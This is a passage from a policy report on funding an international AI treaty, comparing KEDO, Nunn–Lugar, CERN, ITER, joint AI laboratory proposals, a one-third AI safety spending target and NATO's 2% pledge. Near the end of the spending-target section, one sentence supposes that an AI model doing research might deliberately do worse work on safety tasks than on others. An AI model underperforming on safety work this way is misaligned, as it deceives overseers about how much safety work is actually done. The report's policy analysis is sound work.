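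| Completion | Finish dismantling the old reactors | Deliver two working reactors | Never reached |

#### Who paid for the reactors

The United States did not want to pay for the reactors alone. In March 1995 it founded the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) with South Korea and Japan, and 13 members had joined by 2000. The reactors would cost about $4.6 billion. South Korea promised 70%, or $3.2 billion, and Japan promised 22%, or about $1 billion. No one had committed to pay the remaining 8%, nearly $370 million. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Japan covered the gap for two years by paying 30%, after which other contributors had to cover it.

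The United States had negotiated the deal but promised no fixed sum for the reactors. The Arms Control Association's report on the 1998 talks quotes a State Department spokesman as saying the country had not made "a specific financial commitment". South Koreans complained that they were paying most of the bill while Washington took the credit. North Korea was supposed to repay the cost of the reactors over 20 years without interest, but Aoki reports that some KEDO members doubted it ever would.

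In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances* (1994), Clinton told North Korea's leader that he would use the "full powers" of his office to arrange the reactors and the oil. If either failed to arrive for reasons beyond North Korea's control, he would try to provide it from the United States, "subject to the approval of the U.S. Congress". Less than three weeks later, his party lost both houses of Congress to Republicans who mostly disliked the deal. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* explains that the deal was an executive agreement, so Congress had to fund it without ever having voted for it.

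#### Late oil

The United States led the fundraising for the oil. The figures below come from *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor.

| Delivery year | Tonnes delivered | Due by | Finished | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 500,000 | October 1996 | October 1996 | $67.4 million |
| 1997 | 500,327 | October 1997 | January 1998 | $65.0 million |
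| 1998 | 499,910 | October 1998 | February 1999 | $48.7 million |

North Korea eventually received the full amount of oil each year, but in two of the three years it arrived months late. KEDO often lacked the money to buy oil, and by May 1997 it owed banks and suppliers about $46 million. Secretary of State Warren Christopher had told Congress to expect the United States to pay $20 million to $30 million a year, but the oil cost far more. Because the promise was in tonnes, KEDO also bore the risk of price changes. The cost per tonne, including shipping and interest, was $135 in 1996 and $104 in early 1999. An AI treaty that promised a country a fixed number of hours of computing would put the same risk on the donors.

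Late payments made the oil more expensive. By July 1999, interest and charges for ships waiting to unload had cost about $7 million, enough to buy at least 50,000 more tonnes. KEDO monitored how the power stations used the oil, and American officials thought that North Korea had diverted perhaps 5% of it.

In 1998 North Korea complained that the United States was not meeting its obligations and began maintenance at its plutonium separation plant, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 105-652*. North Korea tested a long-range missile that August. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)* reports that Congress cut the $35 million oil budget in September and restored it in October with new conditions, including progress on missiles. The 1994 deal did not cover missiles, so North Korea now had to do more to receive oil that the United States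 had already promised.

#### Who broke the bargain

In October 2002 American officials said North Korea had admitted to a secret programme for enriching uranium, the other main route to a bomb. North Korea later denied the admission. KEDO stopped oil deliveries starting in December. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and restarted its old reactor. When KEDO ended the reactor project in 2006, it blamed North Korea's "continued and extended failure" to take the steps the reactor contract required.

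The text of the deal indirectly supports the American complaint. The freeze applied to the graphite reactors and "related facilities", and the agreement does not mention enrichment. But North Korea also promised to take steps to implement its 1992 declaration with South Korea, which bans enrichment plants. A secret enrichment programme for any purpose would have broken that promise.

How far the programme had got is less certain. *Did North Korea Cheat?* argues that the Bush administration relied on sketchy data, presented a worst case as fact and ignored the difference between enriching uranium for power stations and for weapons. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear weapons, recalled that one reporter could find no official who would really defend the intelligence. Later evidence strongly suggests that some programme existed. Pakistan's president said that the nuclear smuggler A.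 Q. Khan had sent North Korea centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In 2010 North Korea showed American visitors a working enrichment plant.

North Korea's defenders point to broken American promises. KEDO poured the first concrete for the reactors in August 2002, although the target for finishing them was 2003. The two governments never opened the liaison offices they had agreed on, and the United States was slow to lift sanctions. According to an article published by the Arms Control Association, North Korea played tit-for-tat, cooperating when Washington cooperated and retaliating when Washington reneged. The United States had a legal defense on the reactors, since it had promised only to "make arrangements" for them by a target date. Its defense on the oil was weaker because the agreement specified the amount.

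Both sides have a case, but stopping the oil looks like a mistake regardless of who cheated. The Berggruen Institute's *We Are Teetering on the Edge of a Hinge Point* argues that the administration should have fixed the deal's flaws. In 2002 North Korea had no nuclear weapons and very little separated plutonium, and its uranium programme was at an early stage. Ending the deliveries saved $50 million to $70 million a year at 1990s prices, but it removed the main regular benefit North Korea received for keeping its far more advanced plutonium programme frozen.

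Hecker and Serbin (2021), in *North Korea Hinge Points*, estimate that North Korea had material for four to six bombs by 2008, about 25 by 2016 and about 45 by 2020. Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, warns that all these numbers are very uncertain. Nobody can know whether the freeze would have survived if the oil deliveries had continued. North Korea might have built bombs from uranium anyway, though probably later.

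#### What the money bought

KEDO's members had spent $1.56 billion on the reactor project by the time it ended, with the reactors about 35% complete. South Korea paid $1.13 billion of that. Workers had levelled a mountainside and built a port, roads and housing, and North Korea kept about $44.5 million of equipment when they left. South Korea is still paying for the project. By 2024 it had spent 1.88 trillion won on interest, more than the 1.37 trillion won it originally lent, according to Asia Economy's *North Korea Nuclear Development Halts "Inter-Korean Light Water Reactor" Project*. KEDO sends North Korea a claim for damages every year. North Korea has replied only once, in 2011, when it called the claim an "unfair act".

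Chang (2006), in *The Unfinished Project*, argues that the money was not wasted, because without the freeze North Korea could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs. Chang chaired KEDO's board and had reason to defend it, but the argument is sound for plutonium. North Korea never completed its two larger graphite reactors, which together would have been 50 times as powerful as the one in operation.

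### Why the weapons programme achieved more

Nunn–Lugar paid for many small jobs that were each useful on their own. If Congress had ended the program after five years, the silos that contractors had already blown up would have stayed destroyed. Under the reactor deal, North Korea would have received most of its reward at the end, because a reactor that is 35% complete produces no electricity. North Korea would also not have dismantled its old reactors until then. In the meantime they would only have been frozen, and a freeze is easy to reverse.

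Ukraine's January 1994 agreement with Russia and the United States used shorter steps. Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia within ten months, and Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations over the same period. Ukraine and Russia could each see whether the other was delivering before giving up very much. The last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996.

KEDO might have done better with smaller power stations. In 2001 Republican leaders in Congress suggested replacing the reactors with several coal-fired plants, which builders could have finished one at a time. North Korea's electricity grid could not have handled even one of the new reactors, and no KEDO member wanted to pay the billion dollars or more needed to upgrade it. But North Korea wanted reactors, and kept asking for them even after South Korea offered in 2005 to send it two million kilowatts of electricity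 by cable. The recipient has to want a substitute and be able to use it, and no option here met both conditions.

Nunn–Lugar also had stronger support in Congress from the start. Two senators, one from each party, had written the law and defended its budget for years. The Agreed Framework was a president's promise that a hostile Congress had to fund every year. Sharing the cost helped a little, since officials could tell Congress that South Korea and Japan were paying the most. Parties to an AI treaty could put several years of payments into an account, to be released as inspectors confirm each step. A legislature could then refuse to add money but could not hold up a payment that the recipient had already earned.

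Russia also had less to lose than North Korea. It was giving up ageing missiles and still had thousands of warheads, while Chang describes nuclear weapons as North Korea's "last resort for its survival". Ukraine gave up all its warheads for fuel, aid and written assurances about its borders, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. A government that expects AI to decide a future war will remember this, and is unlikely to give up its most advanced AI programme for any amount of money unless it can check that its rivals have stopped too.

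### Could a treaty redirect AI researchers?

The science centre could redirect people cheaply because their salaries had collapsed. An AI researcher who earns $1 million a year makes $11,000, the centre's average per person, in about four days. In 2025 Meta offered a few researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million. Paying the leading companies' 5,000 technical staff, as in the earlier example, would cost $5 billion a year at $1 million each. That is six times what the science centre had spent in total by 2010.

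A fund could concentrate on fewer people. A note to the treaty draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website cites a 2025 interview with David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget to develop a leading model. Paying 150 people $5 million a year each would cost $750 million annually, one and a half times the $500 million inspection budget in the earlier example but far less than companies spend on data centres. Legislators might still find it hard to defend such salaries for people the treaty had just stopped from doing dangerous work.

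During a halt, grants would not have to match today's salaries, because companies that could not train stronger models would have less reason to pay so much. Grants would mainly have to compete with offers from secret projects and countries outside the treaty. If the United States and China both joined, few others could afford to compete. If one of them stayed out, it could probably outbid any public fund.

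Most AI researchers would have better options than an unpaid bomb designer had in 1993. They could move to companies that sell permitted products, much as Russian scientists became traders, and they would be better paid. The fund would matter most to people who want to stay at the frontier of research, for whom computing power and difficult problems might matter as much as money. Many of the Russian scientists in the survey also valued their new contacts with foreign colleagues.

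The fund would need to check what it was paying for, because some alignment research also helps make models more capable, just as some grants to Russian institutes may have supported military work. Reviewers could check projects before each instalment, as the science centre did, but they could not see what a researcher told a former colleague in private. Inspectors can at least count the chips that a large training run needs, so a treaty should rely on controlling chips and use grants so that fewer people have a reason to evade those controls.

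## CERN and ITER: research financed by treaty, and proposals for a joint AI laboratory

The science centre in Moscow paid researchers who stayed at their own institutes, but governments have also built shared laboratories under treaties that commit them to decades of funding. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, collects cash from its members. ITER, a fusion reactor that seven partners are building in southern France, receives most contributions as finished components. Several proposals for a joint AI laboratory use one or both as a model.

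### CERN: cash in proportion to income

Article VII of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bases each member's dues on its average net national income over the latest three years for which statistics are available. The Council, where every member has one vote, approves the scale of dues by a two-thirds majority of all members. It can cap any member's share and reduce the dues of a member with a low income per head.

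According to CERN, its 25 members owe 1.232 billion Swiss francs (CHF) for 2026. Germany pays 20.4% of that, the United Kingdom 15.1%, France 13.0% and Italy 9.6%, so these four governments supply 58% of the total. Estonia pays the least, about CHF 2 million. Shares change because members' economies grow at different rates. Germany's share was 21.1% in 2024, and its bill has since fallen by about CHF 6 million, although the total has risen slightly.

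A new member must make a special contribution towards equipment the other members have already bought, and this money reduces the other members' dues. A government therefore saves less by waiting to join until the equipment is built. An AI treaty could copy this clause almost word for word.

A CERN member loses its vote once its arrears exceed its dues for the current and previous years combined. A member that paid nothing would lose its vote in the third year, about as late as at the UN. But a two-thirds majority of all members can expel a state that fails to meet its essential obligations, and no member has a veto.

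CERN gives its largest contributors some extra weight in the Finance Committee. For the committee to recommend the *Annual Progress Report* (2026) to the Council, a simple majority of members had to vote for it, and those members had to provide at least 51% of contributions. The four largest contributors could block such a recommendation together, but the Council makes the final decision, and each member has one vote there.

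Governments also want contracts for their own companies. CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* rates France and Italy as well balanced for supply contracts, but Germany and the United Kingdom, which together pay more than a third of the dues, as poorly balanced. An AI laboratory would have more trouble spreading its spending among its members, because its biggest purchase would be chips, and one American company, Nvidia, designs most of the best ones.

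Treaty dues have protected CERN's large projects fairly well. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled a bigger American collider after spending about $2 billion on it. CERN's members approved the Large Hadron Collider the next year and finished it in 2008. But in 1996 Germany, short of money after reunification, pressed for lower dues. The CERN Council cut all members' contributions by up to 9%, and CERN had to borrow to finish the collider.

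### ITER: fixed shares, paid in components

ITER's founding agreement took effect in October 2007. The European Union, as host, owes five-elevenths of the construction cost (45.5%). China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States owe one-eleventh each (9.1%). Income does not affect these shares, so India owes as much as the United States. Partners make about nine-tenths of their contributions in kind. Their own companies build magnets, sections of the reactor vessel and other parts, and ship them to France. Every partner may use all the resulting technology, including the six that each contribute only one-eleventh of the cost.

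Two months after the ITER agreement took effect, the US Congress provided $10.7 million for the 2008 fiscal year instead of the $160 million that President Bush had requested, even though the money was to be spent at home. American engineers had to postpone much of their work. Congress restored most of the funding a year later, and the United States paid no penalty.

The United States remained a partner in ITER. In the late 1990s, before there was a treaty, Congress had ended American participation, and the country stayed out until 2003. The 2007 agreement may be why it stayed in this time. The agreement barred partners from leaving for ten years, and any partner that leaves later still owes its share of construction costs.

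| Estimate made in | Start of operation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | About €5 billion to build |
| 2010 | 2019 | €6.6 billion for the EU's share alone |
| 2016 | 2025 | About €4 billion more |
| 2024 | 2034 | About €5 billion more again |

Nobody knows ITER's full cost, because each partner keeps its own accounts. The central organisation credits a partner with a fixed value for each component, whatever it cost to make. If a magnet with a credit of €100 million costs €180 million, the partner supplying it pays the extra €80 million. This gives each partner a reason to control its spending.

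The cost of a delay, by contrast, falls on all the partners. Suppose one of the smaller partners delivers its magnet a year late, which costs the project €330 million in salaries, storage and idle contractors. If the partners divide that by their usual shares, the late partner pays €30 million and the others pay €300 million. A government that wants to save money this year can therefore postpone its component and leave most of the cost of the delay to its partners. Splitting one component among several countries made delays worse. Europe and South Korea each built some of the nine sections of the reactor vessel, and in 2022 ITER had to stop assembly to repair edges that did not fit.

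An AI laboratory could accept contributions in kind more safely than a reactor project, because a computing cluster missing a tenth of its chips still does about nine-tenths of the work, while a reactor missing a magnet does not run at all. Chips, unlike magnets, lose their value within a few years even in storage, so the treaty would have to fix delivery dates as well as quantities. The treaty should also charge a late partner for the whole cost of the delay it causes.

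### What the AI proposals specify

People now use the label "CERN for AI" loosely. According to a comment on the forum post *A CERN for AI is a distraction push for an IAEA instead*, the Simon Institute counted 14 proposals and three existing projects that use it. Some would test companies' models, some would give Europe more computing power, and others would build the most advanced models themselves.

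Three proposals combine a joint laboratory with a ban on similar work elsewhere. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, which Tolga Bilge drafted in 2023, would allow only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory to train models above 10^23 FLOP. The laboratory would also research alignment. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single secure facility with a monopoly on training models above 10^24 FLOP. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes an international laboratory for systems too risky for companies but not risky enough to prohibit.

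The fourth proposal, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), is for a European institution that would build trustworthy general-purpose AI in competition with American companies. It does not include a ban, and it is the only one of the four that gives a cost.

| Proposal | Cost | Who would pay | Who would own or use the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint AI Safety Laboratory, as Scholefield and colleagues describe it | No figure | Not specified | Not specified |
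| MAGIC | No figure | Member states "collectively", with no formula | Signatories share the benefits equitably, after safety checks |
| Framework Convention laboratory | No figure | Not specified | Work must serve "global benefit"; separate protocols could cover benefit-sharing |
| CERN for AI | €30–35 billion over three years | The EU, national governments and companies | Licences to trusted companies; partial rights for companies that fund a programme |

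Petropoulos and colleagues would open full membership to EU and other European Economic Area countries, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. About €25 billion of the proposed funding would go to data centres. The yearly cost would be roughly eight times the dues CERN collects, and if members split the cost as they do at CERN, Germany alone would owe €2.0–2.4 billion a year. Chips last about four years, so members would have to pay to replace much of the equipment soon after the first funding period ended. Some income would come from licences and from renting out spare computing power, but governments would provide most of the money at the start.

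#### Why the estimates could differ so widely

A laboratory's cost depends mostly on whether it has to keep up with the most capable models. Bilge's draft would forbid everyone, including the laboratory, from training a model above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. An H100 chip working at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so the largest permitted run would take about 17 million chip-hours. At $3 an hour, that is $52 million, or about two weeks of CERN's dues. Salaries and repeated experiments would cost more than that one run, but the total could still be far below €30 billion.

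The drawback of the 2023 limit is that a laboratory held to it could not reproduce the much larger models companies have already trained, and would need their owners' permission to study them.

MAGIC has no such upper limit, so its cost is open-ended. It would begin with models of about GPT-4's ability and build stronger ones only after proving those safe. If the proof took ten years, the computing bill might stay modest throughout. Under the Framework Convention, the laboratory's workload would depend on how AI develops. Cass-Beggs and colleagues expect that few models would need the laboratory if progress were slow and safety methods worked well, but that many would if progress outran safety. A fixed budget would suit neither case, so members would have to agree in advance on how contributions rise when the treaty's council moves more systems into the laboratory.

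### A laboratory with commercial rivals

No company competes with CERN to find new particles. Most physicists who use its largest collider are paid by their home universities, but they all have to work with CERN because no other laboratory has a machine like it. AI researchers, by contrast, can get more computing power from a company than from a public laboratory and, at the salaries described earlier, more pay.

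Petropoulos and colleagues report that Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. At that rate, it would spend the equivalent of their proposed laboratory's entire three-year budget in about five months. They argue that money isn't decisive, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built a strong model with relatively few resources. The example is reasonable evidence that a laboratory could catch up with less money, but it is weaker support for one meant to study the most advanced systems first, because DeepSeek was following others.

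Hiring may be a bigger obstacle than the budget. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend a Joint Undertaking, a kind of EU public-private partnership, partly because it can start quickly and set its own pay. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, is a Joint Undertaking and began work ten months after it was proposed. Yet at the end of 2023 it had only 36 staff, and it blamed its recruitment problems partly on a shortage of specialists. A new body could avoid the restrictive hiring rules that EuroHPC chose, but a finance ministry would still have to approve salaries far above those of its own officials.

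Chatham House, a London think tank, adds that a CERN-like body for AI safety would need staff to manage its relations with commercial laboratories. Ho and colleagues suggest dual appointments, which would let company researchers work for the joint project without leaving their employers. This would help with pay and keep the researchers close to the newest models, but their two employers would have different interests whenever a finding might delay a product.

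A ban on private development would remove most of these problems. If only MAGIC could legally train the strongest models, people who wanted to do that work would have to go there, as physicists who need the largest collider go to CERN. Miotti and Wasil argue in *Taking control* (2023) that MAGIC could then research control methods without being drawn into a race. The comparison with CERN fits the three proposals that include a ban much better than the one whose laboratory would compete with companies. But a ban would make the project governments are funding far harder to achieve than a laboratory alone, because they would first have to agree to stop everyone else from training such models.

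A monopoly would also make unpaid dues more serious. When Congress withheld money from ITER, fusion experiments elsewhere continued. If a large member stopped paying MAGIC, no company could lawfully take over the laboratory's frontier research, so the threat of withholding money would give that member more influence over what the laboratory built. A cap on each member's share, like the one CERN's Council can set, would therefore matter more for MAGIC than for a physics laboratory.

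### Who may see the results

CERN's convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available, so members can easily check what they paid for. A joint AI laboratory could not promise the same openness, because some safety research also makes AI more capable.

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it partly to make AI pursue goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT out of a program that continued text, and ChatGPT's success brought far more money into AI development.

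Hausenloy and colleagues warn that research to make AI systems easier to understand could also make them more capable. Scientists at their proposed laboratory might find a way to get the same ability from a smaller opaque model. Anyone who learned the method could then apply it to the largest existing model and get a much more capable one. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want the laboratory to vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from countries that paid for it. Scientists would sign non-disclosure agreements enforceable by prison sentences.

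This creates a funding problem as well as a security problem, because a parliament would be funding research that its own experts might never see. As a partial answer, Ho and colleagues suggest publishing findings that improve safety and letting members jointly own commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply. Members would then get something that non-members did not, which would give each government a reason to pay. But a technique can both improve safety and have commercial value, as human feedback did, and somebody has to decide which rule applies.

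The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* says the national institutes plan to share their most relevant results "as appropriate", which lets each institute withhold whatever it chooses. That may be acceptable among institutes that fund themselves, but states that had paid compulsory dues to a joint laboratory would want a right to its results, with a short list of exceptions.

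#### Confining the laboratory to safety work

Supporters can reply that a joint laboratory could limit itself to evaluation (testing what models can do), verification and alignment, without building advanced AI. It would then cost less, compete less with companies and produce fewer dangerous results. This works better for some of the three kinds of research than for others.

| Research | Access the laboratory needs | How it might help developers build stronger models |
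|---|---|---|
| Verification | Chips and data centres | Very little |
| Evaluation | Often only the ability to send a model questions | Tests show developers what to improve |
| Alignment | Sometimes the model's internal workings | A more obedient model is usually a more useful one |

Verification research is the easiest to share, because a better device for detecting illegal training does not make AI models more capable. Both sides of an agreement also need to trust the device, which gives them a reason to develop it together. The laboratory might still have to keep a few weaknesses in its devices secret until it has fixed them.

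Ho and colleagues think that researchers can develop tests and probe a model for dangerous behaviour through the same kind of connection that customers use, without holding a copy of the model. If a test is published, however, companies can train their models to pass it. The laboratory could publish its methods and keep the test questions secret.

The reply is weakest on alignment. Studying a model's internal workings requires a copy of it, though Ho and colleagues point out that an older and less sensitive model may be enough. More importantly, alignment research protects people only if whoever builds powerful AI uses it. Under a working ban, the joint laboratory would have the only advanced systems, so it could apply a technique to them while keeping it secret. Without a ban, it would have to give the technique to companies, which might use it to build more capable systems.

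A treaty could handle this by having the laboratory publish verification and evaluation methods by default and send alignment findings to a review panel. The panel would need reviewers from both the United States and China, since either country would suspect a panel run by the other of hiding useful discoveries. If the panel reached no decision within, say, 60 days, every member that had paid its dues would receive the finding. Without a deadline, one reviewer could block a decision indefinitely and withhold research that all the members had funded.

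## Spending targets: one-third of AI research for safety, compared with NATO and aid pledges

A joint laboratory needs a budget that all its members accept, whereas under a spending target, companies and governments keep their own money and promise to spend a set share of it on a given purpose. The best-known target for AI is to spend one-third of research funding on safety.

### Where the one-third figure comes from

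In October 2023, scientists from China and the West met near Oxford for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both Turing Award winners, convened the meeting with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. In their closing statement, the participants urged the leading AI companies to spend at least a third of their research and development budgets on safety, and asked governments to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance "in at least the same proportion" (IDAIS, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*, 2023).

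In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) made the same request to major technology companies and public funders. *Science* published the paper in May 2024. All four convenors are among its 25 authors, so it repeats the same group's proposal and is not independent support for the figure.

Neither document is binding, and the request to governments does not specify what the public money should be a proportion of. If it means a third of a government's own AI research budget, a country that funds almost no AI research could meet the target by spending almost nothing.

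Bengio and colleagues count many kinds of work as safety, including interpretability, alignment, tests for dangerous capabilities, defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks, reducing bias, and making systems behave predictably in new situations. The one-third target also covers "ethical use". A company could therefore spend the full third without funding much research on controlling superintelligence.

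Bengio and colleagues chose a third because it would make safety funding "comparable" to funding for AI capabilities. They do not calculate how much research the problem needs. The comparison is also loose, since the two sums would be equal only if half of the remaining two-thirds went on something other than making models more capable. They argue for the target mainly on the grounds that safety research is neglected, citing estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety, and that bigger models will not solve safety problems on their own.

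One objection is that there may not be enough people to spend the money well. *Safety Spending at Scale*, a wiki page, estimates that 2,000 to 3,500 people work full-time on AI safety worldwide. A company with a $10 billion research budget would have to spend $3.3 billion on safety. At $1 million per researcher, that would hire 3,300 people, about as many as the whole field has now. Much of the money would go to chips instead, which makes the target more feasible, but a company that had to reach a third within a year would probably waste some of it.

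### The Venice statement

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Dialogues' third meeting in Venice in September 2024, proposed a series of shared Global AI Safety and Verification Funds. The funds would pay for basic safety research and for ways to check a developer's claims without exposing its secrets. Governments could use these methods first on companies in their own country and later on each other, for example to confirm that a rival had declared its large training runs.

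Under the statement, the funds should grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development. This target is vaguer than one-third, and the statement contains no shares for individual states, no starting sum and no date. It is also inconsistent about whether companies should contribute. In one passage, governments and philanthropists fund the research to keep it independent, but another passage lists corporations among those who should support it.

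Elsewhere in the statement, the scientists proposed that states ignoring global safety standards could lose access to markets. But they attached this penalty to measures such as registering models and reporting incidents, so a state would not face it for giving nothing to the funds.

Zhang said afterwards that many governments, including China's, had used the Dialogues' statements as a reference for their policies. This is weak evidence of influence, because Zhang is a convenor and the organisers published his remark themselves, in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Britain's Alignment Project is probably the closest thing to a Venice fund, but its £27 million is a tiny fraction of what companies spend on AI research.

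### What companies and governments actually spend

No company publishes audited figures for safety spending, and the best recent number is for computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The estimate covers one week at one company, which decided for itself what counted as safety work. Anthropic would have to devote more than five times that share to safety to reach one-third.

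Other estimates count staff. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made what she calls a rough estimate of how many people work on safety at leading AI companies. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives her result as about 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The 11,000 includes people who do no research, such as sales staff, so the share of researchers who work on safety must be higher.

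Publications are a poorer guide to how much research goes to safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers by their titles. Safety's share of publications fell over time at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI. But such counts probably overstate safety's share of the work, because companies keep most of their best capability research secret and have less reason to hide safety research.

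*Safety Spending at Scale* estimates that AI companies spent $400–700 million on safety in 2025 and governments spent $100–200 million. These are guesses, and the wiki's payroll figures multiply assumed staff numbers by assumed salaries. The company range is at least plausible, since 373 people at $1 million each would cost $373 million before the cost of chips. The government range includes national bodies like the AI safety institutes, whose budgets are public but often mix research with testing and policy advice.

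Philanthropists probably spent more than governments. The donors listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave about $570 million in 2025, and Manifund expects them to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Manifund describes many of its numbers as best guesses and warns that some money appears twice because donors fund one another. More than half of the 2026 total is $1 billion that Coefficient Giving, the largest donor, has allocated to catastrophic risks, not all of which are from AI. Manifund expects another $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million of grants, but by 1 November it had not published a list.

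#### Shares of what?

A safety programme's percentage share depends on which total it is measured against. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Safety research gets 5% of the company's total computing power but about 9% of what it uses for research.

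This company could reach one-third in two ways. It could move 13 percentage points from capability research to safety, which would slow the development of stronger models. Or it could move 20 points from serving customers to safety, which would bring safety to 25%, leave capabilities at 50%, and let the company develop stronger models as fast as before. Both would meet a target expressed as a share of research equally well.

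Taking the chips from customers may still be worthwhile. In one of Gan's scenarios, customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service, most of the extra safety work happens early, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. Those percentages depend on assumptions about risk that nobody has been able to test. A treaty meant to slow capability research as well would have to limit it directly.

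### How a company could reach the target without changing its work

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on research, of which $600 million is for safety. It also spends $2 billion on reliability, meaning work to stop its models from making mistakes in customers' code or forgetting instructions. Under pressure to meet a one-third target, it relabels the reliability work as safety. It then moves $2 billion of capability research into a "product development" budget, which the target does not cover.

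| | Research budget | Counted as safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original accounts | $10 billion | $0.6 billion | 6% |
| After relabelling reliability work | $10 billion | $2.6 billion | 26% |
| After also moving $2 billion to product development | $8 billion | $2.6 billion | 32.5% |

The company now needs $67 million of new safety spending to reach the one-third target, instead of the $2.7 billion it would have needed under its original accounts.

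An auditor would find it hard to reject the relabelling outright, because Bengio and colleagues include robustness in their list, and a model that reliably follows instructions is safer in some ways. But such a model is also a better product, so the company would have paid for the work anyway. Climate donors similarly argue about whether a renamed roads programme counts as climate finance.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest counting any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Under this rule, the $2 billion of reliability work would still count as capability research, and the company would still be at 6%. They admit that a precise definition is hard to write. Their rule would also exclude some valuable alignment research that happens to make models more useful. That loss may be acceptable, because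 companies already have a commercial reason to fund research that improves their products.

Even accurate spending figures can overstate how much safety work gets done. If a company used an AI model to do its research, and the model did worse work on safety tasks than on others, the same spending would buy less safety work.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI made the most specific promise of any company. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years, to a new "superalignment" team that would work out how to control superintelligence. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team.

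Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Fortune (2024) reported that the company never gave the team the resources it had promised. Leike wrote when he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI moved its remaining alignment researchers to other teams. The four years run until mid-2027, so it could argue that their work counts towards the pledge, but it has not published figures that would let anyone check.

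The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because "to date" fixed the amount at a fifth of OpenAI's computing power in 2023. If that power tripled every year, the promised amount would be less than 7% of the total in 2024 and under 1% by 2026. OpenAI could have kept its promise while giving alignment a shrinking share. A better pledge would have covered a percentage of each year's computing power and required an outsider to check it.

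### NATO's 2%

NATO's members have had a defence spending target for much longer. In September 2014, the allies that spent less than 2% of GDP on defence promised to "aim to move towards" that level within a decade. They faced no penalty for falling short. NATO's counts of how many allies met the target show what happened next, though it sometimes revises them by one or two.

| Year | Allies at 2% or more | Members |
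|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 | 28 |
| 2022 | 7 | 30 |
| 2023 | About 10 | 31 |
| 2024 | 22 | 32 |
| 2025 (expected) | 31 | 32 |

The remaining member is Iceland, which has no armed forces.

The timing suggests that Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 did more than the pledge to raise defence spending. European allies and Canada together spent about 1.4% of their GDP on defence in 2014, a little under 1.7% in 2021 and 2% in 2024, so the share rose roughly three times as fast after the invasion as before it. Germany, which had missed the target for decades, announced a €100 billion fund for its armed forces three days after the invasion began.

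Geography supports this explanation. Poland and Spain made the same promise in 2014. Ten years later Poland, which borders Ukraine and Russia's Kaliningrad region, spent about 4% of its GDP on defence, and Spain spent about 1.3%.

Spending began to recover before 2022, after years of cuts, and supporters of the pledge can cite this in its favor. But the allies made the pledge six months after Russia seized Crimea, so the recovery may be due as much to fear of Russia as to the pledge. The ten-year deadline may also have hurried a few governments, since it fell in 2024, when the number of allies meeting the target jumped. The pledge probably helped by giving governments a target once they were frightened enough to spend.

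Fear of Russia is a weaker explanation for why the last countries complied. Spain, Belgium, Portugal and Canada reached 2% only in 2025, after President Trump had repeatedly suggested that the United States might not defend allies that spent too little. Those governments faced no greater danger of invasion than a year earlier, but they had more reason to worry about losing American protection.

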